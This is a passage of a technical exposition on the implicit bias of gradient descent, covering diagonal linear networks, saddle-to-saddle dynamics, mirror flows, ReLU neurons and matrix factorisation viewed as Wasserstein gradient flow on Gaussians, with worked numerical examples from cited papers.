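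Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived the potential at every scale for a closely related network in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares. The earlier example with input $(1,2)$ and target 5 shows the transition. Its solution satisfies $\beta_1+2\beta_2=5$ and $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_2/\alpha^2)=2\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_1/\alpha^2)$.

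| $\alpha$ | Solution reached | $\ell_1$ norm | $\ell_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | 3.000 | 2.236 |
| 1 | (0.813, 2.094) | 2.906 | 2.246 |
| 0.1 | (0.110, 2.445) | 2.555 | 2.447 |
| 0.01 | (0.011, 2.494) | 2.506 | 2.494 |

The $\ell_1$ solution here is $(0,2.5)$, and gradient descent comes close to it even with a modest $\alpha$ because the other solutions have clearly larger $\ell_1$ norms. With input $(1,1.1)$ the norms are closer together. The smaller coefficient falls only as about $\alpha^{0.18}$, so making it ten times smaller requires an $\alpha$ some 300,000 times smaller. Woodworth and colleagues proved that an exponentially small $\alpha$ is enough to approximate the $\ell_1$ solution in general and that some problems need it, whereas a polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough for the $\ell_2$ solution. Experiments can therefore appear to contradict the $\ell_1$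 limit when the initialisation is too large.

Depth relaxes this requirement. For networks with $D\ge3$ layers whose layers all start with equal weights, Woodworth and colleagues found the same two limits, but a polynomially small $\alpha$ is enough to approximate the $\ell_1$ solution. The $\ell_1$ limit differs from what weight decay would choose in the same network, because penalising the squared weights of a $D$-layer diagonal network is equivalent to penalising $\sum_i|\beta_i|^{2/D}$, which for $D\geq 3$ favours sparse solutions more strongly than the $\ell_1$ norm does.

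The solutions reached in the two limits can need very different amounts of data to predict well. If the true coefficient vector has $r$ non-zero entries out of $d$, the $\ell_1$ solution needs a number of examples proportional to $r\log d$, while the $\ell_2$ solution needs a number proportional to $d$.

Woodworth and colleagues also looked for a transition to the kernel regime in ordinary networks, where none of these formulas apply. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on MNIST and multiplied the standard initial weights by different factors. Every network fitted all the training labels. Test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% they got by training only the output layer. They found that standard initialisation is just outside the kernel regime. Smaller initial weights would put the network closer to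 the saddle at zero, where training is slow.

### Balance between the layers

Shrinking the product $u_iv_i$ at the start does not guarantee the $\ell_1$ limit. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, studied a network with two copies of each pair, $\beta_i=u_i^+v_i^+-u_i^-v_i^-$, in which the copies start equal and cancel. The potential has the same form as before, with

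$$c_i=2\left(u_i^+(0)^2+v_i^+(0)^2\right).$$

So the sum of the squares determines where the network lies between the two norms, and this sum is smallest for a given product when the layers are equal. Starting every $u$ and $v$ at 0.01 gives a product of 0.0001 and $c=0.0004$, which is well within the $\ell_1$ range for coefficients of ordinary size. Starting at $u=1$ and $v=0.0001$ gives the same product but $c\approx2$, the value in the $\alpha=1$ row of the table.

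Azulay and colleagues simulated sparse regression with 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, five of them truly non-zero. As they made the layers more unequal at initialisation, test error rose towards its kernel-regime level, even when the initialisation scale was very small. They note that the common Xavier initialisation is roughly balanced by construction.

### Jumps from saddle to saddle

A tiny initialisation changes the course of training as well as its end point. The training loss stays flat for long stretches and then drops suddenly. Pesme and Flammarion worked out all of these drops for the two-layer diagonal network.

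For a fixed non-zero $\beta_i$ and a very small $\alpha$, the derivative $\frac12\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/\alpha^2)$ is close to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ times the sign of $\beta_i$. With time measured in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, the accumulated negative gradient is $s_i(t)=-\int_0^t\partial L/\partial\beta_i$. Integrating the mirror flow shows that, in the limit $\alpha\to0$, each $s_i$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, and $\beta_i$ can be positive only while $s_i=1$ and negative only while $s_i=-1$. The coefficient stays at zero while $s_i$ builds up to one of these values. Meanwhile, the network stays at a saddle, where the loss is as low as the active coefficients alone can make it.

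Pesme and Flammarion give an example with two training inputs and two coefficients, where $X^\top X$ has rows $(1,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.1)$ and the loss is zero only at $\beta^*=(-0.2,2)$. (The paper prints the last entry as $-0.2$, but the saddles it lists require 0.1.)

| Time, in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ | Position | Loss | $(s_1,s_2)$ at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | (0, 0) | 0.070 | (1, 0.8) |
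| 10 to 13.3 | (0.2, 0) | 0.060 | (1, 1) |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | (0, 1.6) | 0.006 | (−1, 1) |
| after 46.7 | (−0.2, 2) | 0 | (−1, 1) |

At the origin the first coefficient has the larger gradient, so its total reaches 1 first and it jumps to 0.2, the best value it can take alone. When the second total reaches 1, the first coefficient returns to zero and stays there until its total has fallen to $-1$. The network cannot jump straight to the minimum because the first coefficient is negative there, which requires $s_1=-1$, and an accumulated total cannot jump from 1 to $-1$.

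The general algorithm repeats these steps. Pesme and Flammarion proved that it lowers the loss at every jump and stops after finitely many jumps at the interpolating solution of smallest $\ell_1$ norm. Their only condition on the data holds almost surely for inputs drawn from a continuous distribution. If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients are sparse and well separated in size, the network learns them one at a time, largest first, with $\beta_i^*$ appearing at about time $1/|\beta_i^*|$.

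The path resembles that of the Lasso, which minimises the loss plus $\lambda\|\beta\|_1$, as $\lambda$ falls. The Lasso solution at a given $\lambda$ depends only on the current gradient, and its path is continuous, whereas $s_i$ depends on the whole history and the path jumps. Burger and colleagues had published the algorithm in 2013 as a method for recovering sparse signals, before it was applied to networks. Pesme and Flammarion prove no rate of convergence as $\alpha\to0$, and in their experiments the approximation deteriorated quickly after each saddle. For fully connected linear networks with several layers, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) proves the first jump and conjectures the rest of the path, with support from experiments.

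Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the result to three or more layers with general initial weights. They shrink the initial weights by a common factor $s$ and keep their proportions fixed. In the limit, training minimises a weighted norm,

$$R(\beta)=\sum_i\left(t_i^+\beta_i^++t_i^-\beta_i^-\right),$$

where $\beta_i^+$ and $\beta_i^-$ are the positive and negative parts of $\beta_i$. The weights $t_i^+$ and $t_i^-$ measure how long coefficient $i$ takes to escape from zero upwards or downwards under a gradient of standard size.

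In a two-layer network the escape time is of order $\ln(1/s)$, and the initial proportions add only a constant, which becomes negligible as $s \to 0$. With three layers the coefficient $abc$ escapes in a time of order $1/s$, and the proportions of $a$, $b$ and $c$ change the factor multiplying $1/s$, so their effect remains in the limit. The earlier $\ell_1$ result for deep networks is the case in which this factor is the same for every coefficient.

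The weights in the norm can change which features a network uses. Zhao and colleagues took four features and two examples, with rows $(1,0.5,0.7,0)$ and $(0.5,1,0.1,0.7)$ and targets 1 and 0. The solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm uses features 3 and 4, with coefficients 1.43 and $-0.20$. Halving the weight on the first coefficient changes the solution to features 1 and 4, with coefficients 1.0 and $-0.71$. Both solutions are sparse, but they would make different predictions on new data. To approach the small-initialisation limit in a simulation, the researchers started from parameters of scale $10^{-60}$ and needed high-precision arithmetic, so the theorem describes ordinary initialisations only loosely.

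The results above all concern squared error. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that, with the logistic loss, even a large initialisation leads to an $\ell_1$-like preference if training continues long enough.

### When a mirror flow exists

The derivation worked because the speed of each product depended on the product and a constant. Most ways of building coefficients from weights do not have this property. Let $w=G(\theta)$ be the coefficients of a linear model, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $G$. Gradient flow on $\theta$ moves the coefficients according to

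$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-JJ^\top\,\nabla L(w).$$

For this to be a mirror flow, $JJ^\top$ must be the inverse Hessian of some convex function of $w$. That is impossible if training can reach the same $w$ with different weights that give different values of $JJ^\top$.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, found a test that does not require guessing the potential. Call $G$ commuting if moving the weights along the gradient of one coefficient and then along the gradient of another gives the same result in either order. In terms of derivatives, every pair $i,j$ must satisfy

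$$\nabla^2G_j\,\nabla G_i-\nabla^2G_i\,\nabla G_j=0 .$$

If this condition holds, the weights depend only on the accumulated gradient for each coefficient, not on the order in which the gradients arrived. Li and colleagues proved that, under some regularity conditions, the coefficients then follow a mirror flow. The flow's potential depends on the parameterisation and the initial weights but not on the loss or the data, so the preference is fixed before training. Diagonal networks satisfy the condition because each coefficient has its own weights, which makes both terms in the condition zero.

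Sharing weights between coefficients usually breaks the condition. For example, two weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ can give the coefficients $G_{11}=u_1^2$ and $G_{12}=u_1u_2$, two entries of the matrix $uu^\top$. Following the gradient of $G_{11}$ for a suitable time doubles $u_1$. Following the gradient of $G_{12}$ for a time $\ln 2$ takes $(u_1,u_2)$ to $(1.25u_1+0.75u_2,\;0.75u_1+1.25u_2)$. The order matters, because starting from $(1,0)$, doubling $u_1$ first gives $(2.5,1.5)$ and doubling it second gives $(2.5,0.75)$. Li and colleagues used these two entries to prove that gradient flow on a matrix factorisation $UU^\top$ is not a mirror flow in general.

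If a parameterisation is commuting, gradient flow on its parameters is equivalent to a mirror flow. Li and colleagues proved only that a slightly weaker condition is necessary for this equivalence, and they conjecture that the weaker condition is also sufficient. Conversely, they showed that every mirror flow arises from gradient flow under some commuting parameterisation.

Failing the test does not always mean that no function describes the end point. Consider a fully connected linear network with one hidden neuron, $f(x)=a\,(v\cdot x)$, with coefficients $w=av$ and a balanced start, $a^2=\|v\|^2$. The inverse of $JJ^\top$ is then

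$$\frac{1}{\|w\|}\left(I-\frac{ww^\top}{2\|w\|^2}\right),$$

which is not the second-derivative matrix of any function. Multiplied by $\sqrt{\|w\|}$, however, it becomes the second-derivative matrix of $\frac23\|w\|^{3/2}$. The multiplication only changes how fast the flow runs along its path, so the end point is the same.

Azulay and colleagues introduced this change of clock and used it to show that a fully connected two-layer linear network with one output, started from a vanishingly small initialisation, reaches the solution of smallest $\ell_2$ norm. From an equally small initialisation, the diagonal network reaches the solution of smallest $\ell_1$ norm. Multiplying weights together therefore does not by itself favour sparsity. Each product in the diagonal network belongs to one input coordinate, which singles out the coordinate axes, while the fully connected network treats all directions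 alike.

### A single ReLU neuron

Most practical networks are not linear in their input either. The ReLU function returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, studied a single neuron, $f(x)=\max(0,w\cdot x)$, trained by gradient flow from $w=0$. If a strictly increasing function replaced ReLU, the flow would end at the nearest interpolating solution, as in a linear model, but with ReLU it does not always do so.

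One example uses three training inputs, $(3,-1,0)$, $(4,2,0)$ and $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$, with targets 16, 18 and 0. For every $\gamma\ge0$, every weight vector $(5,-1,s)$ with $s\le0$ fits the data exactly, and the shortest is $(5,-1,0)$. Gradient flow ends at $s=0$ for $\gamma=0$, but at about $s=-0.04$ for $\gamma=1$, $-0.11$ for $\gamma=2$ and $-0.21$ for $\gamma=5$.

The third example causes the difference. Early in training the second weight is positive, so the neuron's output on this example is positive when it should be zero, and the correction pushes the third weight below zero. Later the second weight turns negative, the output becomes exactly zero, and the example stops influencing the weights. The third weight then stays where it was, so its final value depends on how far the example had moved it by that point.

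Suppose that, for every data set, the flow ended at an interpolating solution that minimised the same function $R(w)$. Every point on the half-line $(5,-1,s)$ fits the data for both $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=1$, but the flow ends at a different point for each $\gamma$. Both points must minimise $R$ on the half-line, so $R$ is equal at the two. Rotating and rescaling the data extends this equality to every non-zero $w$, so $R(w)=R(w+z)$ whenever $z$ is perpendicular to $w$ and about 0.8% as long. Chains of such steps connect vectors in all directions and lead to ever longer vectors. Vardi and Shamir concluded that, in three or more dimensions, $R$ must be constant on all non-zero $w$ and so cannot favour one non-zero solution over another.

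The theorem rules out an exact description by a function of the weights alone. A function that also depends on the training data could still work, and Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for one that does so in a simple way. They also proved that the $\ell_2$ norm is approximately right. If $w^*$ is the interpolating solution nearest to the start $w_0$, then

$$\|w_\infty-w_0\|\le2\,\|w^*-w_0\| .$$

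Because ReLU never decreases, the flow never moves away from any interpolating solution, including $w^*$. So $w_\infty$ is no further from $w^*$ than $w_0$ was, and the triangle inequality gives the factor 2. In the counterexample, the final weight vector exceeds the length of the shortest solution by much less than this bound allows. Even for $\gamma=5$, it is less than 0.1% longer.

Adding an output weight $v$, so that $f(x)=v\max(0,w\cdot x)$, gives a conserved quantity $\|w\|^2-v^2$, as in the product model. From a vanishingly small start, training therefore reaches only balanced solutions, with $\|w\|=|v|$. Vardi and Shamir argue that a function of the weights can capture only this balance. Their argument rests on an assumption about the limit of small initialisation, which they checked by simulation but did not prove.

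The difficulty comes from examples that stop contributing to the gradient. A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope where ReLU is flat, so every example contributes until the neuron fits it. For a single leaky ReLU neuron with an output weight, Azulay and colleagues found an explicit function such that the end point of training satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising it subject to fitting the data.

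## Matrix factorisation, where the transport distance is exact and low rank wins over small norm

When the weights form full matrices, the $W_2$ distance describes training exactly, even at finite width. The standard test problem is matrix completion, where we know some entries of a matrix and have to fill in the rest, as when a film service predicts ratings that its customers have not given. This is impossible for an arbitrary matrix but becomes possible if the matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few of them.

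Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, considered symmetric $n\times n$ matrices with no negative eigenvalues, which are exactly the matrices of the form $X=UU^\top$. They trained all the entries of an $n\times n$ matrix $U$ by gradient descent, so the factorisation did not limit the rank of $X$.

Suppose that $X_{11}=1$ and $X_{12}=2$. Then $X_{22}$ can be any number from 4 upwards. The value 4 gives a matrix of rank 1 and also the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values and, for these matrices, equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). Much of the dispute about where training ends concerns problems in which the lowest-rank solution differs from the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

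### Training as the motion of a Gaussian cloud

Let $F(X)$ be the squared error on the known entries and $G$ its gradient with respect to $X$. Gradient flow on the loss $\frac12F(UU^\top)$ gives

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=-GU,\qquad \frac{dX}{dt}=-(GX+XG),$$

where the second equation follows from the first by the product rule. It contains no $U$, so the starting value of $X$ determines its whole path.

Let a cloud of particles have a centred Gaussian distribution with covariance $X$ and loss $\frac12F(X)$. Hardion and Lacombe (2026), in *The Wasserstein gradient flow of the Sinkhorn divergence between Gaussian distributions*, write a $W_2$ gradient flow as a continuity equation. The velocity at $x$ is minus the gradient of the first variation, which is the change in loss per unit of mass added at $x$. For this loss the first variation is $\frac12x^\top Gx$, so the velocity is $-Gx$. A linear velocity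 keeps the cloud Gaussian, and its covariance changes at the rate $-(GX+XG)$, which is the equation for training. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) sets this equivalence as an exercise, up to a rescaling of time. With the loss and distance used here, no rescaling is needed.

The mean squared speed of the particles, $\operatorname{tr}(GXG)$, also equals the sum of the squared speeds of the entries of $U$. This would not hold for every motion of the weights. Replacing $U$ by $UQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, leaves $X$ unchanged, so the weights can move without changing the cloud's distribution. The spinning cloud that the Benamou–Brenier formula rules out has the same kind of unnecessary motion. Gradient flow has none because the matrix multiplying $U$ in its velocity is symmetric. *Bridging the Gap Between Variational Inference and Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2023) calls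 such a path of weights the horizontal lift of the path of covariances.

### The Bures–Wasserstein distance

Let $A=UU^\top$ and $B=VV^\top$. If we measure the distance between $U$ and $V$ entry by entry but allow $V$ to rotate first, the result is the $W_2$ distance between the two Gaussians:

$$\min_Q\|U-VQ\|_F^2=\operatorname{tr}A+\operatorname{tr}B-2\operatorname{tr}\big(A^{1/2}BA^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}=W_2^2\big(\mathcal N(0,A),\mathcal N(0,B)\big).$$

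Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The square root of the middle expression is the Bures–Wasserstein distance between $A$ and $B$.

Expanding the left-hand side gives $\operatorname{tr}A+\operatorname{tr}B-2\operatorname{tr}(U^\top VQ)$. The best $Q$ makes the last trace equal to the sum of the singular values of $U^\top V$. The squares of these singular values are the eigenvalues of $U^\top BU$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $A^{1/2}BA^{1/2}$, and the first equality follows.

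Let $\varepsilon$ be a standard Gaussian vector, and set $x=U\varepsilon$ and $y=VQ\varepsilon$. Then $x$ and $y$ have covariances $A$ and $B$, and their mean squared distance is $\|U-VQ\|_F^2$. Each rotation $Q$ therefore gives a coupling of the two Gaussians, as *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017) show in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* that no coupling has a smaller mean squared distance than the best rotation gives. Under any coupling, the mean squared distance is $\operatorname{tr}A+\operatorname{tr}B-2\operatorname{tr}M$, where $M$ is the covariance between $x$ and $y$. The joint covariance cannot have negative eigenvalues, so $\operatorname{tr}M$ cannot exceed the value that the best rotation attains.

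With one weight, $U=1$ and $V=-2$ are 3 apart. The only non-trivial $Q$ is a change of sign, which turns $V$ into 2 and reduces the distance to 1. This is $W_2$ between Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 2. For a $2\times2$ example, take

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariances are $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(1,4)$. The squared distance between the factors, summed entry by entry, is 10. Swapping the columns of $V$ reduces it to 2, which matches the formula, $5+5-2\cdot4=2$. Halfway along the straight line between the aligned factors, both standard deviations are 1.5, so the covariance is $\operatorname{diag}(2.25,2.25)$ rather than the average, $\operatorname{diag}(2.5,2.5)$.

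Gaussians are convenient here but not necessary. According to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), $W_2$ on all distributions gives the same distance if we treat those with equal second moments as equivalent.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In a linear model, gradient flow ends at the perfect fit nearest to its start. The analogous result for matrix factorisation, with distance measured in $W_2$, holds only approximately from an ordinary starting point. For example, if the one known quantity is $X_{11}+2X_{22}=5$ and training starts at $X=I$, the flow ends at $\operatorname{diag}(1.351,1.825)$, while the nearest fit in $W_2$ is $\operatorname{diag}(1.325,1.838)$.

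When training starts close to zero, the guessed solution is the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. This is the nearest fit because a cloud concentrated at the origin has squared distance $\operatorname{tr}X$ from a Gaussian with covariance $X$, and $\operatorname{tr}X$ is the nuclear norm of $X$. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured from experiments, without the transport argument, that gradient flow reaches this solution when a fixed full-rank starting matrix is multiplied by $\alpha$ and $\alpha\to0$.

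In their simulations, gradient descent from a small start accurately recovered a $50\times50$ matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements. They also tried about 150,000 small completion problems, covering every pattern of four known entries in a symmetric $3\times3$ matrix. Most solutions from small starts had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm.

They proved the conjecture for the case where the measurement matrices commute and training starts at a multiple of the identity. Each measurement matrix $A_i$ defines a known quantity $\operatorname{tr}(A_iX)$. If these matrices commute, they share eigenvectors, and training reduces to the diagonal network of the previous section. The $\ell_1$ norm favoured there, applied to the eigenvalues of $X$, is the nuclear norm. The measurement matrices in matrix completion rarely all commute, because those for two entries in the same row do not.

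One result already fitted the conjecture badly. On about 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, gradient descent on the factors reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, above the minimum of 8,391. Its test error was still lower than that of the minimum-norm solution, at 0.263 against 0.288. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged similar gaps in their simulations and suggested that the starting point might not have been small enough, that there might have been numerical error, or that the conjecture might need weakening.

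### Deeper products

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, replaced the two factors with a product of $N$ matrices. They extended the proof for commuting measurement matrices to every depth, and the solution again had the smallest nuclear norm. If the commuting case were a reliable guide, depth would not change which solution gradient descent finds.

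Their experiments contradicted this. They completed random $100\times100$ matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from varying numbers of entries. With many known entries, factorisations of all depths recovered the true matrix, and so did minimising the nuclear norm. These cases cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the solution with the smallest norm also has the lowest rank. With fewer entries, gradient descent found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank (a continuous measure that is close to 1 when one singular value dominates). This effect was stronger for products of three or four matrices, which also recovered the missing entries more accurately.

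They explained the effect of depth with a formula for the singular values. If the layers start balanced, each singular value $\sigma$ of the product, with singular vectors $u$ and $v$, obeys

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=-N\,\sigma^{2-2/N}\;u^\top\nabla\ell(W)\,v ,$$

where $\ell(W)$ is the loss as a function of the product $W$. Under the same gradient, a singular value of 1 moves 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 when $N=2$, about 464 times as fast when $N=3$ and 1,000 times as fast when $N=4$. Large singular values therefore pull away from small ones, and this can happen without any norm being minimised.

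### A problem in which every norm grows

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a problem small enough to solve by hand. The known entries of a $2\times2$ matrix are $W_{12}=W_{21}=1$ and $W_{22}=0$, and $W_{11}=x$ is missing. Every perfect fit has determinant $-1$.

| $x$ | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
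| 1 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 1.00 |

Under gradient flow with balanced layers, the determinant of the product $W$ never changes sign. If it starts positive, which happens with probability one half under common random initialisations, however small their scale, then $W_{11}W_{22}$ must stay above $W_{12}W_{21}$. As training fits the known entries, $W_{12}W_{21}$ approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, so $W_{11}$ has to grow without limit. Every norm of $W$ grows with it, while the effective rank falls towards 1.

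Razin and Cohen proved this for any depth of two or more, provided the loss tends to zero. They proved that the loss does tend to zero for two layers starting from a multiple of the identity, and observed the same in experiments at other depths. If $W_{22}$ is small but non-zero, the norms stay finite but can end far above their minimum.

For $X=UU^\top$, however, the construction does not separate rank from nuclear norm. If $X_{12}=1$ and $X_{22}=\epsilon>0$, then $X_{11}\ge1/\epsilon$ because $X$ must be positive semidefinite. Setting $X_{11}=1/\epsilon$ gives both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm, so the fit nearest to zero in $W_2$ also has the lowest rank. Refuting the conjecture in the Gaussian setting therefore requires a different example.

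### Adding rank one step at a time

Under the flow, $X=UU^\top$ keeps its initial rank at any finite time, because $U(t)$ is $U(0)$ multiplied by an invertible matrix. Hardion and Lacombe find the same restriction when the loss is the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport cost, to a target Gaussian. If the starting covariance is zero in a direction where the target's is not, the flow converges to the wrong Gaussian. The flow can therefore favour low rank only by leaving $X$ very small in some directions.

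Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explain how this happens. Near $X=0$, $\nabla F$ is almost constant, so $U$ grows as $e^{tQ}U(0)$ with $Q=-\nabla F(0)$. The part of $X$ along an eigenvector of $Q$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ grows as $e^{2\mu t}$. If two eigenvalues are 2 and 1 and both parts start at $10^{-6}$, the faster one reaches 1 while the slower one is still at $10^{-3}$, so the matrix is almost rank 1.

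They describe the whole path by an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from zero and add a tiny component along the top eigenvector of $-\nabla F$.
2. Run gradient descent with the rank limited to 1 until it stops.
3. If $-\nabla F$ still has a positive eigenvalue, add a tiny component along its top eigenvector, raise the rank limit by one and continue.
4. Otherwise stop, because the current matrix minimises $F$.

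This is the matrix counterpart of the saddle-to-saddle motion in diagonal networks. For the first phase, Li, Luo and Lyu proved that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation follows the algorithm's path, provided that the largest eigenvalue of $-\nabla F(0)$ is positive and not repeated. If that phase ends at a perfect fit, so does the flow. For later phases they needed further conditions, which they expected to hold in general but did not prove. Because the algorithm is greedy, it may not find the lowest-rank fit.

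The first-phase theorem is enough to refute the conjecture. In a symmetric $4\times4$ matrix, let the known entries be $X_{13}=1$ and $X_{14}=X_{23}=R$, with $R>1$. Setting the diagonal entries to $R$ and the other missing entries to 1 gives a perfect fit of rank 2 with nuclear norm $4R$, the smallest possible. Another perfect fit, $vv^\top$ with $v=(1,R,1,R)$, has rank 1 and nuclear norm $2R^2+2$. Gradient flow converges to this second fit as the starting scale goes to zero. For $R=100$ the norms are 400 and 20,002. In transport terms, the flow ends at a perfect fit whose squared distance from the origin is about 50 times that of the nearest one.

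When $R$ is large, training gets close to that limit only for extremely small $\alpha$. For $R=100$, the two largest eigenvalues of $-\nabla F(0)$ are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the two directions grow almost equally fast. When the first reaches ordinary size, the second is about $\alpha^{0.01}$ times as large, which is 0.87 for $\alpha=10^{-6}$. Making the second ten times smaller would require shrinking $\alpha$ by a factor of about $10^{100}$. The two directions are nearly those that make up the rank-2 fit, so training from any starting point normally used in practice should end close to the smallest nuclear norm. With $R=2$ the norms are only 8 and 10, but shrinking $\alpha$ by a factor of about 400 is enough for the same tenfold reduction.

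Depth removes much of this sensitivity. Li, Luo and Lyu proved that with three or more layers, starting from a multiple of the identity, the flow comes within a distance of order $\alpha$ of the rank-1 solution, whatever the gap between the eigenvalues. The result assumes that this solution fits perfectly and that some regularity conditions hold. In experiments on a $20\times20$ matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known, deeper products passed much closer to the algorithm's stopping points than two-layer ones did, though using more than three layers brought little further improvement.

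### The geometry of deeper networks

The link with $W_2$ is exact only for products of two matrices. *The implicit bias phenomenon in deep learning* (Rauhut, 2024) presents a theorem by Bah, Rauhut and colleagues for any number of balanced layers. It shows that the product of the layers follows a gradient flow on the matrices of fixed rank, under a distance that depends on the depth $N$. When the matrix is a single positive number, the distance between $x$ and $y$ is proportional to $|x^{1/N}-y^{1/N}|$. If $x$ and $y$ are variances, this is the difference between their standard deviations for $N=2$, as in $W_2$, whereas for $N=3$ it is a difference of cube roots.

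This geometry suggests another explanation for where gradient flow ends. Cohen, Menon and Veraszto computed the volume the geometry assigns to the region around each matrix, which becomes infinite as the rank drops. In their small matrix-completion experiments in 2022, gradient flow tended towards solutions of large volume. A large volume does not by itself attract a deterministic flow, so a proof would need a source of randomness, perhaps the initial weights.

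Rauhut lists a 2021 result by Stöger and Soltanolkotabi that gradient flow on $UU^\top$ recovers matrices from random Gaussian measurements. For deeper products, he reports simulations in which gradient descent recovers a $20\times20$ matrix of rank 2 and says that no satisfying theory yet explains them.

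## Very wide two-layer networks as moving distributions of neurons

In a matrix factorisation, $UU^\top$ is the sum of $u_ju_j^\top$ over the columns $u_j$ of $U$. The output of a network with one hidden layer is likewise a sum over its neurons, so $W_2$ can measure how far training moves the distribution of neurons.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

Let $u=(w,\theta)$ be the weights of one neuron, whose output is $\Phi(u;x)=w\,\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$ for an activation function $\sigma$ such as ReLU or tanh. A network with $m$ neurons computes their average,

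$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi(u_i;x)=\int\Phi(u;x)\,d\mu(u),$$

where $\mu$ puts mass $1/m$ at the weights of each neuron. The integral also makes sense when $\mu$ is a continuous distribution, which it can become in the mean-field limit $m\to\infty$.

With residuals $r_k=f(x_k)-y_k$ on $n$ training examples, the squared loss $F(\mu)=\frac1{2n}\sum_k r_k^2$ is convex in $\mu$. If we build a network by taking half its neurons from one network and half from another, its output is the average of the two outputs, and its loss is at most the average of the two losses. Averaging the weights need not satisfy this bound. For example, the tanh neurons $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both compute $\tanh x$, but their average, $(0,0)$, computes zero.

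### From gradient descent to a continuity equation

A small movement of neuron $i$ changes $f(x)$ by $\frac1m\nabla_u\Phi(u_i;x)\cdot du_i$, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $u_i$ has a factor $1/m$. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, multiply the gradient by $m$ to cancel it, which only changes the unit of time. Gradient flow is then

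$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=v_t(u_i),\qquad v_t(u)=-\nabla_u\Big[\frac1n\sum_{k}r_k\,\Phi(u;x_k)\Big].$$

The bracket is the first variation $F'(\mu)(u)$, because adding a little mass $\varepsilon$ at $u$ changes the output on $x_k$ by $\varepsilon\Phi(u;x_k)$.

All the neurons follow the same velocity field and influence one another only through the residuals. For the identity activation and one example with input 1 and target 1, the velocity is $(1-f)(\theta,w)$. These are the same equations as for the single product $\theta_1\theta_2$, except that $f$ is now the average product over all neurons.

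Now take any smooth function $\varphi$ of a neuron's weights. Its average over the network changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\varphi\,d\mu_t=\frac1m\sum_i\nabla\varphi(u_i)\cdot v_t(u_i)=\int\nabla\varphi\cdot v_t\,d\mu_t .$$

Because this holds for every $\varphi$, it is equivalent to the continuity equation

$$\frac{\partial\mu_t}{\partial t}+\nabla\cdot(\mu_tv_t)=0,\qquad v_t=-\nabla F'(\mu_t).$$

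The width $m$ has disappeared from the equation and remains only in the starting distribution.

### Why the distance is W2

If the neurons moved with some other velocity field $v$, the loss would change at the rate $\int\nabla F'(\mu)\cdot v\,d\mu$. Among all fields with the same mean squared speed, the one that lowers the loss fastest points along $-\nabla F'(\mu)$. That mean squared speed,

$$\frac1m\sum_i\Big|\frac{du_i}{dt}\Big|^2=\int|v_t|^2\,d\mu_t,$$

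is the integrand of the Benamou–Brenier formula.

For this to be steepest descent in $W_2$, the neurons must also move the distribution with the least possible mean squared speed. The other velocity fields that move it in the same way are $v_t+z$ with $\nabla\cdot(\mu_tz)=0$, where $z$ is motion that leaves the distribution unchanged, like the spinning of the round cloud. Since $v_t$ is the gradient of a function, integration by parts gives $\int v_t\cdot z\,d\mu_t=0$. The mean squared speed of $v_t+z$ is therefore $\int|v_t|^2d\mu_t+\int|z|^2d\mu_t$, which is smallest when $z=0$, the field that training uses. Acciaio and colleagues recall the general theorem that this least value is the square of the distribution's speed in $W_2$, where the speed is the limit of $W_2(\mu_s,\mu_t)/|s-t|$ as $s\to t$.

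Over a whole run, the relation weakens to an inequality. Matching each neuron's starting weights with its own final weights is one coupling of $\mu_0$ and $\mu_T$, and the optimal coupling can only be cheaper:

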